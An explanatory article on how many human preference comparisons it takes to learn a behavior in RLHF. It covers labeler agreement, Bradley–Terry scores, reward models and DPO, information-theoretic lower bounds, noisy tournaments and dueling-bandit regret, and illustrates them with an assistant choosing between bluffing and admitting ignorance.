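# How many comparisons it takes to pin down a behavioral preference

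## Comparisons, noisy labels and the training they feed

A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Language model developers collect thousands of these judgments from paid labelers or ordinary users, then train a model to give more answers of the preferred kind. The method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although some newer versions do not use reinforcement learning. Developers use it for behavior that is hard to write down as a rule, such as how much detail to include in an answer or how to respond when the model does not know the facts.

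Human judgments are expensive. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert puts the cost of even a smaller contract with a data vendor at about half a million dollars. A developer who wants to train a particular behavior therefore wants to know how many comparisons it takes. That number depends heavily on how noisy each label is and how training uses the labels.

### Why people compare answers instead of scoring them

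An alternative to comparisons is to ask people to grade each answer by itself, say from 1 to 100. OpenAI tried this in one of the first RLHF projects on text. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that people found it hard to make fine distinctions consistently this way, and that comparisons were almost as useful as numbers on synthetic tasks. Different people may score the same answer differently, and each person's own scores are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of human scores, the typical labeler gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar-prompt pairs they had rated. Some of that spread may be reasonable, since similar prompts are not identical.

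A cleaner test gives people the same task both as a comparison and as a score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven of these experiments on Amazon's crowdwork platform, with 100 people in each. About half the tasks in a sense favored comparison from the start, because they had a right answer that few people can put a number on. For example, people erred 17% of the time when asked which of two distances between cities was longer, but the error was 46% when the researchers ordered the distances by people's numerical estimates. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks. But consistency hardly differed in the task most like judging a chatbot's prose, which was rating advertising taglines. Disagreement there was 29% with comparisons and 31% with scores.

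More recent evidence, on a matter of taste, is more favorable to comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods. Agreement between the experts' rankings (where 1 is perfect) was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings, and comparisons kept their advantage when both methods used the same number of judgments. The researchers still needed some ratings, because comparisons put the paintings in order but didn't show whether the best of them was any good.

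A comparison is easier to answer than a request for a score, but it gives less information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, while a score from 0 to 100 could in principle carry more than six. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for this. Many labeling forms also record how much better the labeler thinks the preferred answer is, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

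### One labeled pair

Suppose an assistant receives a question it cannot answer, and there are 16 ways it could respond, such as inventing an answer, offering a hedged guess, changing the subject, or saying plainly that it does not know. The developer wants the model to use the best one.

A user asks who built the organ in a certain village church, and the model has no information about it. Answer A is "Henry Marsh of Leeds built it in 1874." Answer B is "I don't know who built it. The parish records would be the place to look." A labeler picks B, which adds one comparison to the dataset: a record of the prompt, the chosen answer B and the rejected answer A. The record shows only that the labeler judged B better than A, so B may still not be a good answer.

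Another labeler, who likes a definite reply and can't check the date, might pick A. Suppose labelers pick the better way 70% of the time. The *gap* is that rate minus the 50% expected from a coin toss, here 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. In a harder version of the example, they pick the better way only 55% of the time, so the gap is 0.05. Two polite admissions of ignorance might easily be that close.

### Turning choices into scores

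Most preference training rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model every answer has a score *r*, and the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(\text{B beats A}) = \sigma(r_B - r_A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% win rate, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A win rate *p* corresponds to a lead of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so 70% means a lead of about 0.85 and 55% means a lead of about 0.20.

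Bradley–Terry leads add up, so if B beats A 70% of the time and C beats B 70% of the time, C leads A by 1.69 and should win 84% of their comparisons. Among sixteen ways with Bradley–Terry scores, the higher-scoring one therefore cannot win exactly 70% of the time in every pair. The example still uses 70% for every pair because it keeps the arithmetic simple and errs on the cautious side by treating every pair as neighbors in the ranking.

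The formula uses only the differences between scores, so comparisons determine the scores only up to an added constant. Scores of 2 and 1.15 predict exactly the same choices as 102 and 101.15. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the constant can differ from one prompt to the next, so an answer that scores 3 on one question is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. Human choices also may not follow any set of scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from this problem.

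### From labels to a changed model

The classic recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. The recipe begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. For the assistant with 16 ways, the written answers might include some frank admissions of ignorance, so that the model already gives such replies sometimes before anyone compares replies.

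Next comes the *reward model*, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts it to make this loss small:

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* the chosen answer, *y<sub>l</sub>* the rejected one, and the average runs over all recorded comparisons. A reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of 0.693. If labels favor the better way 70% of the time, the best possible loss is 0.611, reached when the better way's score leads by 0.85. At 55%, the best possible loss is 0.688, barely below 0.693, so it takes a great many labels to tell a real lead from chance.

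A count of comparisons can also overstate how much independent judgment went into a dataset. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled them all together as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data.

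In the third stage the language model itself changes. Seen as a *policy*, π, it gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers with high scores. Left alone this goes wrong, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those people compared. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π<sub>ref</sub>, normally the SFT model, and maximize

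$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. Ziegler and colleagues either kept the weight β constant or adjusted it during training to reach a chosen divergence. A limit of this kind is called a *KL budget*.

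The divergence budget matters as much as the labels for how far behavior moves. Suppose that the starting model bluffs 90% of the time and admits ignorance 10% of the time, and that the reward model has learned the correct lead of 0.85 for admission, which corresponds to a 70% preference. The policy that maximizes the objective multiplies each starting probability by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales. With β = 1, admissions rise only to 21%, and the divergence from the starting model is 0.05. With β = 0.1, admissions rise to 99.8% and the divergence is 2.3.

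*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. They solved the formula for the best policy backwards, so that an answer's score becomes β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels in a comparison of two answers. What remains, written *s* here, goes straight into the Bradley–Terry loss:

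$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Training raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and it adjusts the policy most when the policy's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. It uses the same comparisons as before, with the same noise.

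### How often labelers agree

Published datasets rarely include the probability that a labeler picks the better answer, because nobody has an independent record of which answer is better. They often include the rate at which two labelers agree. If each picks the better answer with probability *p*, independently of the other, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², or ½ + 2 × gap², where the gap is *p* − ½. Two labelers who are each right 70% of the time agree only 58% of the time. An agreement rate of 70% is evidence of a gap considerably larger than 0.2.

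The figures come from different kinds of work. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers compared their own choices with those of crowdworkers. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers gave a single verdict covering both helpfulness and harmlessness. *TaP* (2025) reports a check of 300 randomly selected samples.

| Source | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied chance of picking the better answer |
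|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | crowdworkers, overall verdict | 61.65% | 74% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% | 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | trained labelers | 72.6% | 84% |
| *TaP* | annotators | nearly 80% | 89% |
| 16-way example | two labelers | 58% | 70% |
| 16-way example, hard case | two labelers | 50.5% | 55% |

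Some pairs are harder to judge than others, but the last column is based on the assumption that all pairs are equally hard and all labelers equally reliable. Under that assumption, the example is noisier than any of the datasets. An agreement rate of 72.6% would also result if everyone found 45% of the pairs obvious and chose at random on the other 55%. Researchers at OpenAI agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest pairs of summaries and about 65% of the hardest, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

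The closest match to the example comes from people who judged the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants return after three days and judge 75 of their comparisons again, with their earlier choices hidden. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time overall, and 58.6% of the time where they had first called one answer only slightly better. The second figure is almost exactly the agreement expected from two independent labels at 70%. It comes from only 29 pairs, 17 of which matched, so it is weak evidence, but it makes 70% a sensible figure for answers of similar quality. No dataset here directly establishes 55%, but it is plausible for near-ties, which an average conceals and which a developer choosing among 16 related behaviors will often encounter.

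Some published agreement figures are much higher than the raw labels would give because the developers removed disagreement from the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs, where kappa is agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The developers collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded pairs on which even those three differed widely. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels of an earlier dataset built in much the same way. Filtered datasets of this kind also take more labeling than their size suggests, since the 40,476 pairs took over 120,000 individual judgments.

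Narrower questions help too. When the crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* judged helpfulness by itself, agreement rose from 61.65% to 69.00%. A developer who cares about one behavior should probably ask about that behavior alone.

Not all disagreement between labelers is noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that labelers disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and judged that more than three quarters of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. In the first dataset, a fifth of the disagreements they examined involved two different styles of refusal, which is similar to the choice between two ways of saying "I don't know". A win rate of 55% may mean that everyone is unsure, or that 55 people in 100 firmly prefer one style and 45 the other. In the second case, more labels from the same people would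 measure the 55% more precisely but would not reduce the disagreement.

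## Deciding what has to be learned, and the fewest comparisons that could do it

The number of comparisons a developer needs depends first on what the developer wants to learn. With a few hundred labels, the developer could find out which of two ways of admitting ignorance is more popular when people split 55 to 45. Ranking all 16 ways would take thousands. Finding out which way serves users better on average may be impossible if each user gives only one label, however many users there are.

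### Five possible targets

The simplest thing to learn is which of two options is better. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) poses this problem for two models, where the only unknown is the probability that a random evaluator prefers model B. The developer only needs to know whether that probability is above or below one half. The paper discards ties and treats the result as a best case. If labelers call a third of the pairs ties, it takes 150 judgments to get 100 usable comparisons.

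A developer with 16 ways to choose from may need only the best one, not the order of the other 15. A full ranking is more useful when the best way is sometimes unavailable. For example, an assistant that cannot suggest where to look for the organ builder's name needs the next-best reply. But a ranking can take far more comparisons. In *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (2017), Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A's gap over C is at least as large as the larger of A's gap over B and B's gap over C. Even then, the comparisons needed for a ranking grow with the square of the number of options, while those needed to find a near-best option grow only in proportion to that number.

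A reward model has more to learn, because it must score any answer to any prompt, including answers nobody has compared. Scores also measure how far apart two answers are, which a ranking does not. In the earlier example with β = 1, a lead of 3 for admitting ignorance would have raised admissions to 69%, compared with 21% for a lead of 0.85, even though the ranking is the same. Pukdee and colleagues find that scores are easier to learn when preferences are lopsided and the comparisons connect the answers well. If labelers compared eight of the ways only with each other, and the other eight only with each other, no number of labels would show how the two groups compare.

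The developer ultimately wants a policy, and a good policy may not require the exact scores. Comparisons never determine the scores completely, but as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, this does no harm if every reward function that fits the preferences leads to the same best policy. Even so, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs cases in which the true reward is simpler than the best policy, so learning the reward first can take less data than training the policy directly, as DPO does.

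With any of these targets, the developer also has to decide how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Suppose 75% of users prefer a hedged guess to a plain admission by 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and 25% prefer the admission by 4 points because a wrong guess causes them serious problems. The guess wins 55% of comparisons, but the admission's average score is higher by 0.25. One label per user can't reveal this difference in averages, because a population in which everyone slightly prefers the guess would produce the same data. Aiyer and Shao (2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*) show that the developer can recover the average by giving each user the same pair several times. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average score that matters. This result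 assumes that a user's repeated answers are independent, which is hard to arrange when people remember the question.

### Counting the possibilities

A simple count gives a minimum for any target with a finite number of possible answers. Each comparison has two outcomes, so *n* comparisons can produce at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> different records of labels, even if the developer chooses each pair after seeing the earlier labels. If the truth could be any of *N* possibilities, each needs a record of its own. Otherwise two of them would lead to the same conclusion, and one conclusion would be wrong. Therefore

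$$2^n \ge N, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \log_2 N$$

Three ways, for example, have six possible orders. Two comparisons give only four records, so a ranking of three can take three comparisons.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies this argument to rankings in general. Sixteen ways have 16! possible orders, about 20.9 trillion. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 44.25, so a full ranking takes at least 45 comparisons even if every label is correct. *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements* (Stober and Weiß, 2022) showed by exhaustive computer search that the minimum is 46. This disproved the computer scientist Donald Knuth's conjecture that 45 would be enough.

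Comparing every pair of 16 options takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons. Most are unnecessary if people's preferences follow an order, because a developer who knows that C beats B and B beats A doesn't need to ask about C and A. Without an order, each pair could go either way regardless of the others, so there are 2<sup>120</sup> possible sets of preferences, and the developer has to ask about all 120 pairs.

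Counting the possible answers gives a much weaker bound when the goal is to find the best of 16 options. There are only 16 possible answers, so the bound is 4 comparisons, but the true minimum is 15. The reason, given by Cremer (2026) in *Selecting the 7th Smallest of 16 Elements Takes Exactly 28 Comparisons*, is that every option except the best has to lose at least once, and each comparison has only one loser. A knockout tournament with rounds of 8, 4, 2 and 1 comparisons finds the winner in exactly 15. Identifying the second best as well takes 18 comparisons in total, by a classical formula that Cremer cites, so finding a fallback for the assistant takes only three more.

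### What a noisy label is worth

People do not label perfectly, so a label usually carries less than one bit. Suppose the developer has no idea which of two answers is better. That is one bit of uncertainty. After a label that is right 70% of the time, the odds are 70 to 30, and 0.881 bits of uncertainty remain. The label has supplied 0.119 bits. For a label that is right with probability *p*, the general formula is

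$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Information theorists call this the capacity of a noisy channel, the most information that one use of the channel can carry on average. At 55% it is 0.0072 bits. Dividing the 44.25 bits in a ranking by the capacity gives a minimum of about 373 comparisons at 70% and about 6,100 at 55%. For small gaps, the capacity is close to 2.9 × gap², so a gap one quarter the size takes roughly 16 times as many comparisons.

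| What the developer wants to know | Possibilities | Minimum with perfect labels | Floor at 70% | Floor at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 | 9 | 139 |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 15 | 34 | 554 |
| Full ranking of 16 | 20.9 trillion | 46 | 373 | 6,125 |
| Winner of every pair, with no order assumed | 2<sup>120</sup> | 120 | 1,011 | 16,608 |

The figures in the last two columns are the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities divided by the capacity, rounded up. They apply when a developer wants to be almost certain of the answer. The figures for the best of 16 are especially optimistic because they use the weak bound of 4 bits.

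### How sure and how close

No number of noisy labels gives complete certainty. Ten labelers who are each right 70% of the time can all be wrong. A developer therefore has to choose a *failure probability*, usually written δ, the acceptable chance of a wrong answer.

For a single pair, a simple rule is to keep collecting labels until one answer is ahead by a fixed number. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyzes this rule. If labels are right 70% of the time, a lead of four keeps the chance of error below 5% and takes at most 10 labels on average. A lead of six keeps it below 1% and takes at most 15. If labels are right 55% of the time, the same error limits require leads of 15 and 23, which take at most 150 and 230 labels on average. Lowering the error limit from 5% to 1% therefore raises the maximum average by about half, while lowering label accuracy from 70% to 55%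 makes it about 15 times as large.

Accepting some risk of failure does not greatly reduce the number of comparisons a ranking needs. Fano's lemma, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a standard tool for proving lower bounds, relates the chance of error to the number of possibilities. In one common form, the labels must supply at least (1 − δ) log<sub>2</sub> *N* − 1 bits, where δ is the accepted chance of error and *N* is the number of possibilities. For ranking 16 options with labels that are right 70% of the time, the minimum falls from 373 comparisons to 346 if δ is 5%, and to 178 if δ is 50%.

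A developer can also accept an answer that is only nearly right. Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, define this *error tolerance*, ε, in terms of the gap. An option counts as good enough if the best option's gap over it is at most ε. A ranking counts as good enough if it reverses only pairs whose gap is at most ε. Under their assumptions, finding a good-enough option takes a number of comparisons proportional to

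$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

where *n* is now the number of options. Halving the tolerance quadruples the cost, while going from a 5% to a 0.25% failure probability only doubles it.

The tolerance matters most in the hard case. If the best way beats every other way only 55% of the time, a tolerance of 0.05 makes all 16 acceptable, and the developer could pick one at random. But the developer doesn't know this in advance and still needs labels to rule out a larger gap. The rule for single pairs adapts fairly well to the size of the gap. With the lead set at 15, the right level for a 55% win rate, a pair with a true win rate of 70% takes only about 38 labels.

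Tolerance lowers the counting bound because rankings that differ only within the tolerance count as one possibility. Suppose the 16 ways form four groups of four near-ties, and the developer needs to know only which ways belong in which group and how the groups rank. That leaves about 63 million possibilities, or 25.9 bits, and the bound at 70% drops from 373 comparisons to 219. The saving is limited for long lists. *Compression in the Space of Permutations* (2014) shows that with moderate error allowed, the number of comparisons still grows as *n* log *n*, although the tolerance affects the constant.

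### Why the real cost is above the floor

The counting bound does not give the developer a procedure for choosing pairs. It also assumes that every label can supply as much information as its noise allows, but labels often supply less. For example, a developer who is already fairly sure that C beats A learns little by comparing them again.

Gu and Xu prove that no method reaches the capacity floor for long lists. Even a developer already given the correct order would have to check it by comparing neighbors, with enough labels on each pair to make a mistake unlikely. This checking adds a second term to the number of comparisons needed, and the total is about a quarter above the capacity floor at both 70% and 55%. If the same proportion held for 16 ways, ranking them would take around 460 comparisons at 70% and 7,650 at 55%, but the result is exact only as the list grows very long.

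A simple method needs even more labels. The developer could use a sorting procedure that never needs more than 46 comparisons, repeating each comparison until one answer leads by nine labels. If each label is correct 70% of the time, this takes up to about 1,035 labels on average and gives the correct ranking at least 95% of the time. At 55%, the required lead is 35 labels and the total rises to about 16,100. Both totals are nearly three times the floor.

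The calculation also treats each label as independent, but the 36 pairwise labels from one InstructGPT ranking of nine answers are not. Nine answers have only 9! possible orders, so the labels together carry at most 18.5 bits, about half the 36 bits that independent labels could carry.

### How assumptions lower the floor

Assuming that preferences follow an order reduces the problem from 120 bits to 44.25, and stronger assumptions can reduce it much further. In the simplest model that Jamieson and Nowak consider, the 16 ways have known positions on a line, perhaps from the most confident bluff to the bluntest admission, and people prefer whichever of two ways is closer to their ideal point. Only 121 rankings are then possible, and seven perfect labels are enough to identify the right one.

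The number of comparisons needed also depends on what is assumed about the size of the gaps. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning* (Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues, 2018) shows that if the options merely have a consistent order, finding the best of *n* options can take a number of comparisons proportional to *n*². The number becomes proportional to *n* under the slightly stronger assumption that when A is preferred to B and B to C, A's gap over C is at least as large as the smaller of the other two gaps.

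Earlier evidence, like an assumption, can reduce what has to be learned. A developer who is already 90% sure that admission beats bluffing has 0.47 bits left to learn, less than half of what someone with no idea has to learn. This is also one reason a pretrained model might need relatively few labels.

The same counting applies to policies, although the possibilities no longer form a finite list. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replaces *N* with the smallest number of reward functions needed for every candidate to be within a chosen tolerance of at least one of them. Its lower bound on the amount of feedback grows with the logarithm of that number. A developer who can rule out many candidate rewards beforehand therefore needs less data.

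These savings depend on the assumptions being true. Some users might like both confident answers and blunt admissions but dislike everything in between. Their ranking is not among the 121, so after seven labels the developer would have the wrong ranking, and no contradictory label would reveal the mistake.

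## Finding the best of several behaviors from noisy comparisons

### Repeating one comparison

The simplest way to choose between two answers is to collect a fixed number of labels and go with the majority. Suppose *m* people each compare the bluff about the church organ with the plain admission, and each independently picks the better answer with probability ½ + gap. The majority goes wrong only if the better answer's share of the labels falls below its expected value by at least the gap. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, an average of *m* independent quantities between 0 and 1 falls short of its expected value by *t* or more with probability at most *e*<sup>−2*mt*²</sup>. Putting the gap in place of *t* gives

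$$P(\text{wrong majority}) \le e^{-2m\,\text{gap}^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,\text{gap}^2}$$

labels are enough for a failure probability of δ. For δ = 5%, that means 38 labels if people pick the better answer 70% of the time, and 600 if they pick it 55% of the time. Halving the gap quadruples the cost, because the gap enters the formula as a square.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of labels needed. Under the exact binomial distribution, 17 labels keep the chance of a wrong majority below 5% when each label is right 70% of the time, and about 270 do so at 55%. Stopping once one answer has a large enough lead takes even fewer labels, on average at most 10 and 150 respectively.

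### A knock-out tournament among 16 options

With perfect labels, a knock-out tournament finds the best of 16 behaviors in 15 matches. With one noisy label per match, the best behavior would win all four of its matches only 24% of the time if labels are 70% accurate, and 9% of the time if they are 55% accurate. Each match therefore needs repeated labels.

Only the four matches that involve the best way need the right result. If the worse of two bluffs wins their first-round match, the final winner doesn't change, because the best way will beat either of them later. To keep the total failure probability below 5%, the developer can allow 1.25% for each of those four matches. At 70%, the formula gives 55 labels per match, or 15 × 55 = 825 in all. At 55%, it gives 877 per match, or 13,155 in all. Requiring all 15 matches to be right would raise the total at 70% to 1,080.

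More options mean more rounds, and each match has to be a little more reliable. Falahatgar and colleagues avoid most of the extra labeling by using fewer labels per match in the early rounds, where there are many matches, and more in the later ones. With 16 options, halving the permitted failure probability each round, starting at 2.5%, only reduces the total from 825 labels to 797. Matches in the same round can run at the same time, so a developer with many labelers can finish the tournament in four batches.

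A better saving comes from stopping each match early. At 70%, a lead of six labels is enough for a 1.25% failure probability and takes at most 15 labels on average, so the tournament averages at most 225. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, prove how much further any method could go. When every label is right with the same known probability *p*, finding the best of *n* options takes on average at least

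$$\frac{n\,\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}}{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

comparisons in the worst case. This is a much better floor for 16 options than the 34 and 554 that came from counting possibilities. For very small failure probabilities, Zhu and colleagues also have a method that nearly reaches it. They find the best of a small random sample, compare everything else with that option, and hold a tournament among the few that seem to beat it.

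| Task, with 5% failure probability | Labels at 70% | Labels at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two, fixed number (Hoeffding) | 38 | 600 |
| Better of two, stopping at a lead (average, at most) | 10 | 150 |
| Best of 16, knock-out with fixed matches | 825 | 13,155 |
| Best of 16, knock-out stopping at a lead (average, at most) | 225 | 3,300 |
| Best of 16, lower bound of Zhu and colleagues (average) | 76 | 1,284 |

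### When the gap is unknown

All these budgets depend on a gap that the developer has to guess. A developer who plans for 70% and buys 55 labels per match will find the best behavior only a little over a third of the time if the true figure is 55%.

It is possible to test a pair without knowing the gap. Wang and Ding (2026), in *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit*, use a test that continues until the observed share of wins differs from one half by more than

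$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2m(m+1)/\delta\big)}{2m}}$$

where *m* is the number of labels so far. This margin shrinks slowly enough that the developer can check it after every label without raising the error above δ. The price is high. With δ at 5%, a pair with a 70% win rate typically takes around 170 labels, and a pair with a 55% win rate takes around 4,000.

The worst case for such a test is a near-tie between two bad options. Two styles of changing the subject might be equally unpopular, and the test could use thousands of comparisons to decide which one advances, even though the winner would then lose in the next round. In Wang and Ding's simulations, the best option's gap over its rivals stayed at 0.30 while the smallest gap among all pairs shrank. Each time the smallest gap halved, the average number of comparisons rose about 4.6-fold, although the best option was as easy to recognize as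 before.

Capping the length of each match removes the problem. Suppose the developer knows that the best behavior beats each rival by at least some gap *g*. A match that is still undecided after a number of labels proportional to 1/*g*² is then unlikely to involve the best behavior, so either option can advance. The developer needs to know only this minimum gap.

Wang and Ding's proof also applies to the 825-label tournament. It requires only that the best way be a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The other 15 ways need not have a consistent order. The number of labels needed then grows in proportion to the number of options. The quadratic growth mentioned earlier arises when the best option may beat some others by a negligible margin. A known lower limit on its gaps rules this out.

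### Learning while people use the answers

So far the labels have come from paid labelers before release, and only the number of labels mattered. A developer may instead learn from users of a released assistant by showing them two answers and recording which one they pick. Every comparison between two bad answers then leaves a user with a bad answer. Yisong Yue and colleagues posed this problem in 2009 under the name *dueling bandits*. At each step a learner chooses two options, sees which one wins, and uses the result to choose the next two. Much of the early work concerned search engines, where a system can mix the results of two ranking methods and see which method's results people click.

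*Identification* means naming the best option with a stated probability of being right, using as few comparisons as possible. *Regret* measures how much worse the options shown were than the best one, added up over all comparisons. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) defines the regret of one comparison as the average of the best option's gaps over the two options shown. If the best option wins 70% of the time against every rival, its gap over each is 0.2 (0.7 minus 0.5), so comparing two rivals adds 0.2 to the regret and comparing the best option with a rival adds 0.1. Comparing the best option with itself adds no regret but gives no information about which option is best.

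This measure makes sense if the user has to accept both answers, but a more lenient one is more suitable if the user can take the better answer. Chen and Frazier (2017), in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, count a comparison as a loss only when the best option is missing from the pair. Their method, Winner Stays, tracks each option's wins minus losses. It compares the current leader with a challenger until one total pulls ahead, then compares the winner with the next challenger. Each full round through the options gives the leader a bigger lead, so the best option becomes harder to displace. The expected number of comparisons without the best option therefore stays finite however long the system runs. For 16 options, their bound on this number is 2,900 if the better option in every pair wins at least 70% of the time. At 55%, the bound is 142,400, so the guarantee is of little practical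 use with gaps that small.

The two goals call for different amounts of certainty. A developer who stops after naming a winner can accept a 5% chance of error, but that is too high for a system that goes on showing the winner for a million more comparisons, because a wrong choice would add regret each time. In *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) therefore advise against searching for the best option and then committing to it. Too short a search makes the commitment risky, and a long search builds up regret. Their algorithm keeps each option as a candidate until the evidence rules it out.

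They also show that the learner does not have to update after every label. Over *T* comparisons, about log *T* batches are enough to nearly match the best regret of a fully sequential method. For 10,000 comparisons that is around nine batches, which suits the way developers buy labels.

### What it costs to rule out a losing option

Komiyama and colleagues prove how many comparisons each losing option must receive if the learner is to keep its regret low in the long run. Suppose an option loses to some rival with probability *p*. If the learner rules it out by comparing it with that rival, the number of comparisons is at least about

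$$\frac{\ln T}{d(p,\tfrac12)}, \qquad d(p,\tfrac12) = p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-p)\big)$$

Here *d* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly labels from a pair with win rate *p* become implausible under the assumption that the pair is evenly matched. The logarithm of *T* appears because the learner needs to reduce the chance of wrongly dropping the best option to about 1/*T*.

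For *T* = 10,000 and a win rate of 70%, *d* is 0.082, and each of the 15 losing options needs about 112 comparisons, or about 1,680 in total. If all of these comparisons are against the best option, the total regret is about 168. Showing random pairs for all 10,000 comparisons would produce a regret of 1,875.

At 55%, *d* is only 0.005, so each losing way needs about 1,840 comparisons. All 15 need about 27,600, which is more than the 10,000 available. The formula describes the long run, which a system with 10,000 users and gaps of 0.05 never reaches. Such small gaps do occur. In one of Komiyama and colleagues' examples, which uses six ranking methods from a real search engine, the best method won only 54% to 61% of its comparisons.

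The same paper gives an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound. For each option, the algorithm takes the rivals that seem to be beating it, multiplies the number of comparisons against each by *d* for the observed win rate, and adds up the results. An option with a large total is very unlikely to be the best. The algorithm keeps testing the options whose totals are within about ln *t* of the smallest, where *t* is the number of comparisons so far.

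The learner can rule out an option by showing that any other option beats it, not necessarily the best one. Komiyama and colleagues give an example with four options. The best beats each of the others 60% of the time, while the other three form a cycle in which each loses to one of the others 90% of the time. With *T* = 10,000, ruling out one of these three takes about 457 comparisons with the best option, but only 25 with the option that beats it 90% of the time.

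### Finding the right opponent

This possibility changes the cost of identification too. Earlier work had put the number of comparisons needed to find a Condorcet winner at around

$$\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\,\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}$$

where the sum runs over the losing options and Δ<sub>*i*</sub> is the best option's gap over option *i*. With a 5% failure probability and 15 losing ways, this is 1,123 at 70% and 17,974 at 55%, before constant factors. A single near-tie can dominate the sum. If the best way beats 14 others 70% of the time but beats a hedged guess only 51% of the time, the hedged guess alone contributes almost 30,000.

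*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that this is often far too pessimistic. If the hedged guess loses 90% of the time to a reply that points to the parish records, its term in the sum falls from nearly 30,000 to 19. The learner doesn't need to know how the hedged guess compares with the best way, because an option that loses to any other option can't be a Condorcet winner.

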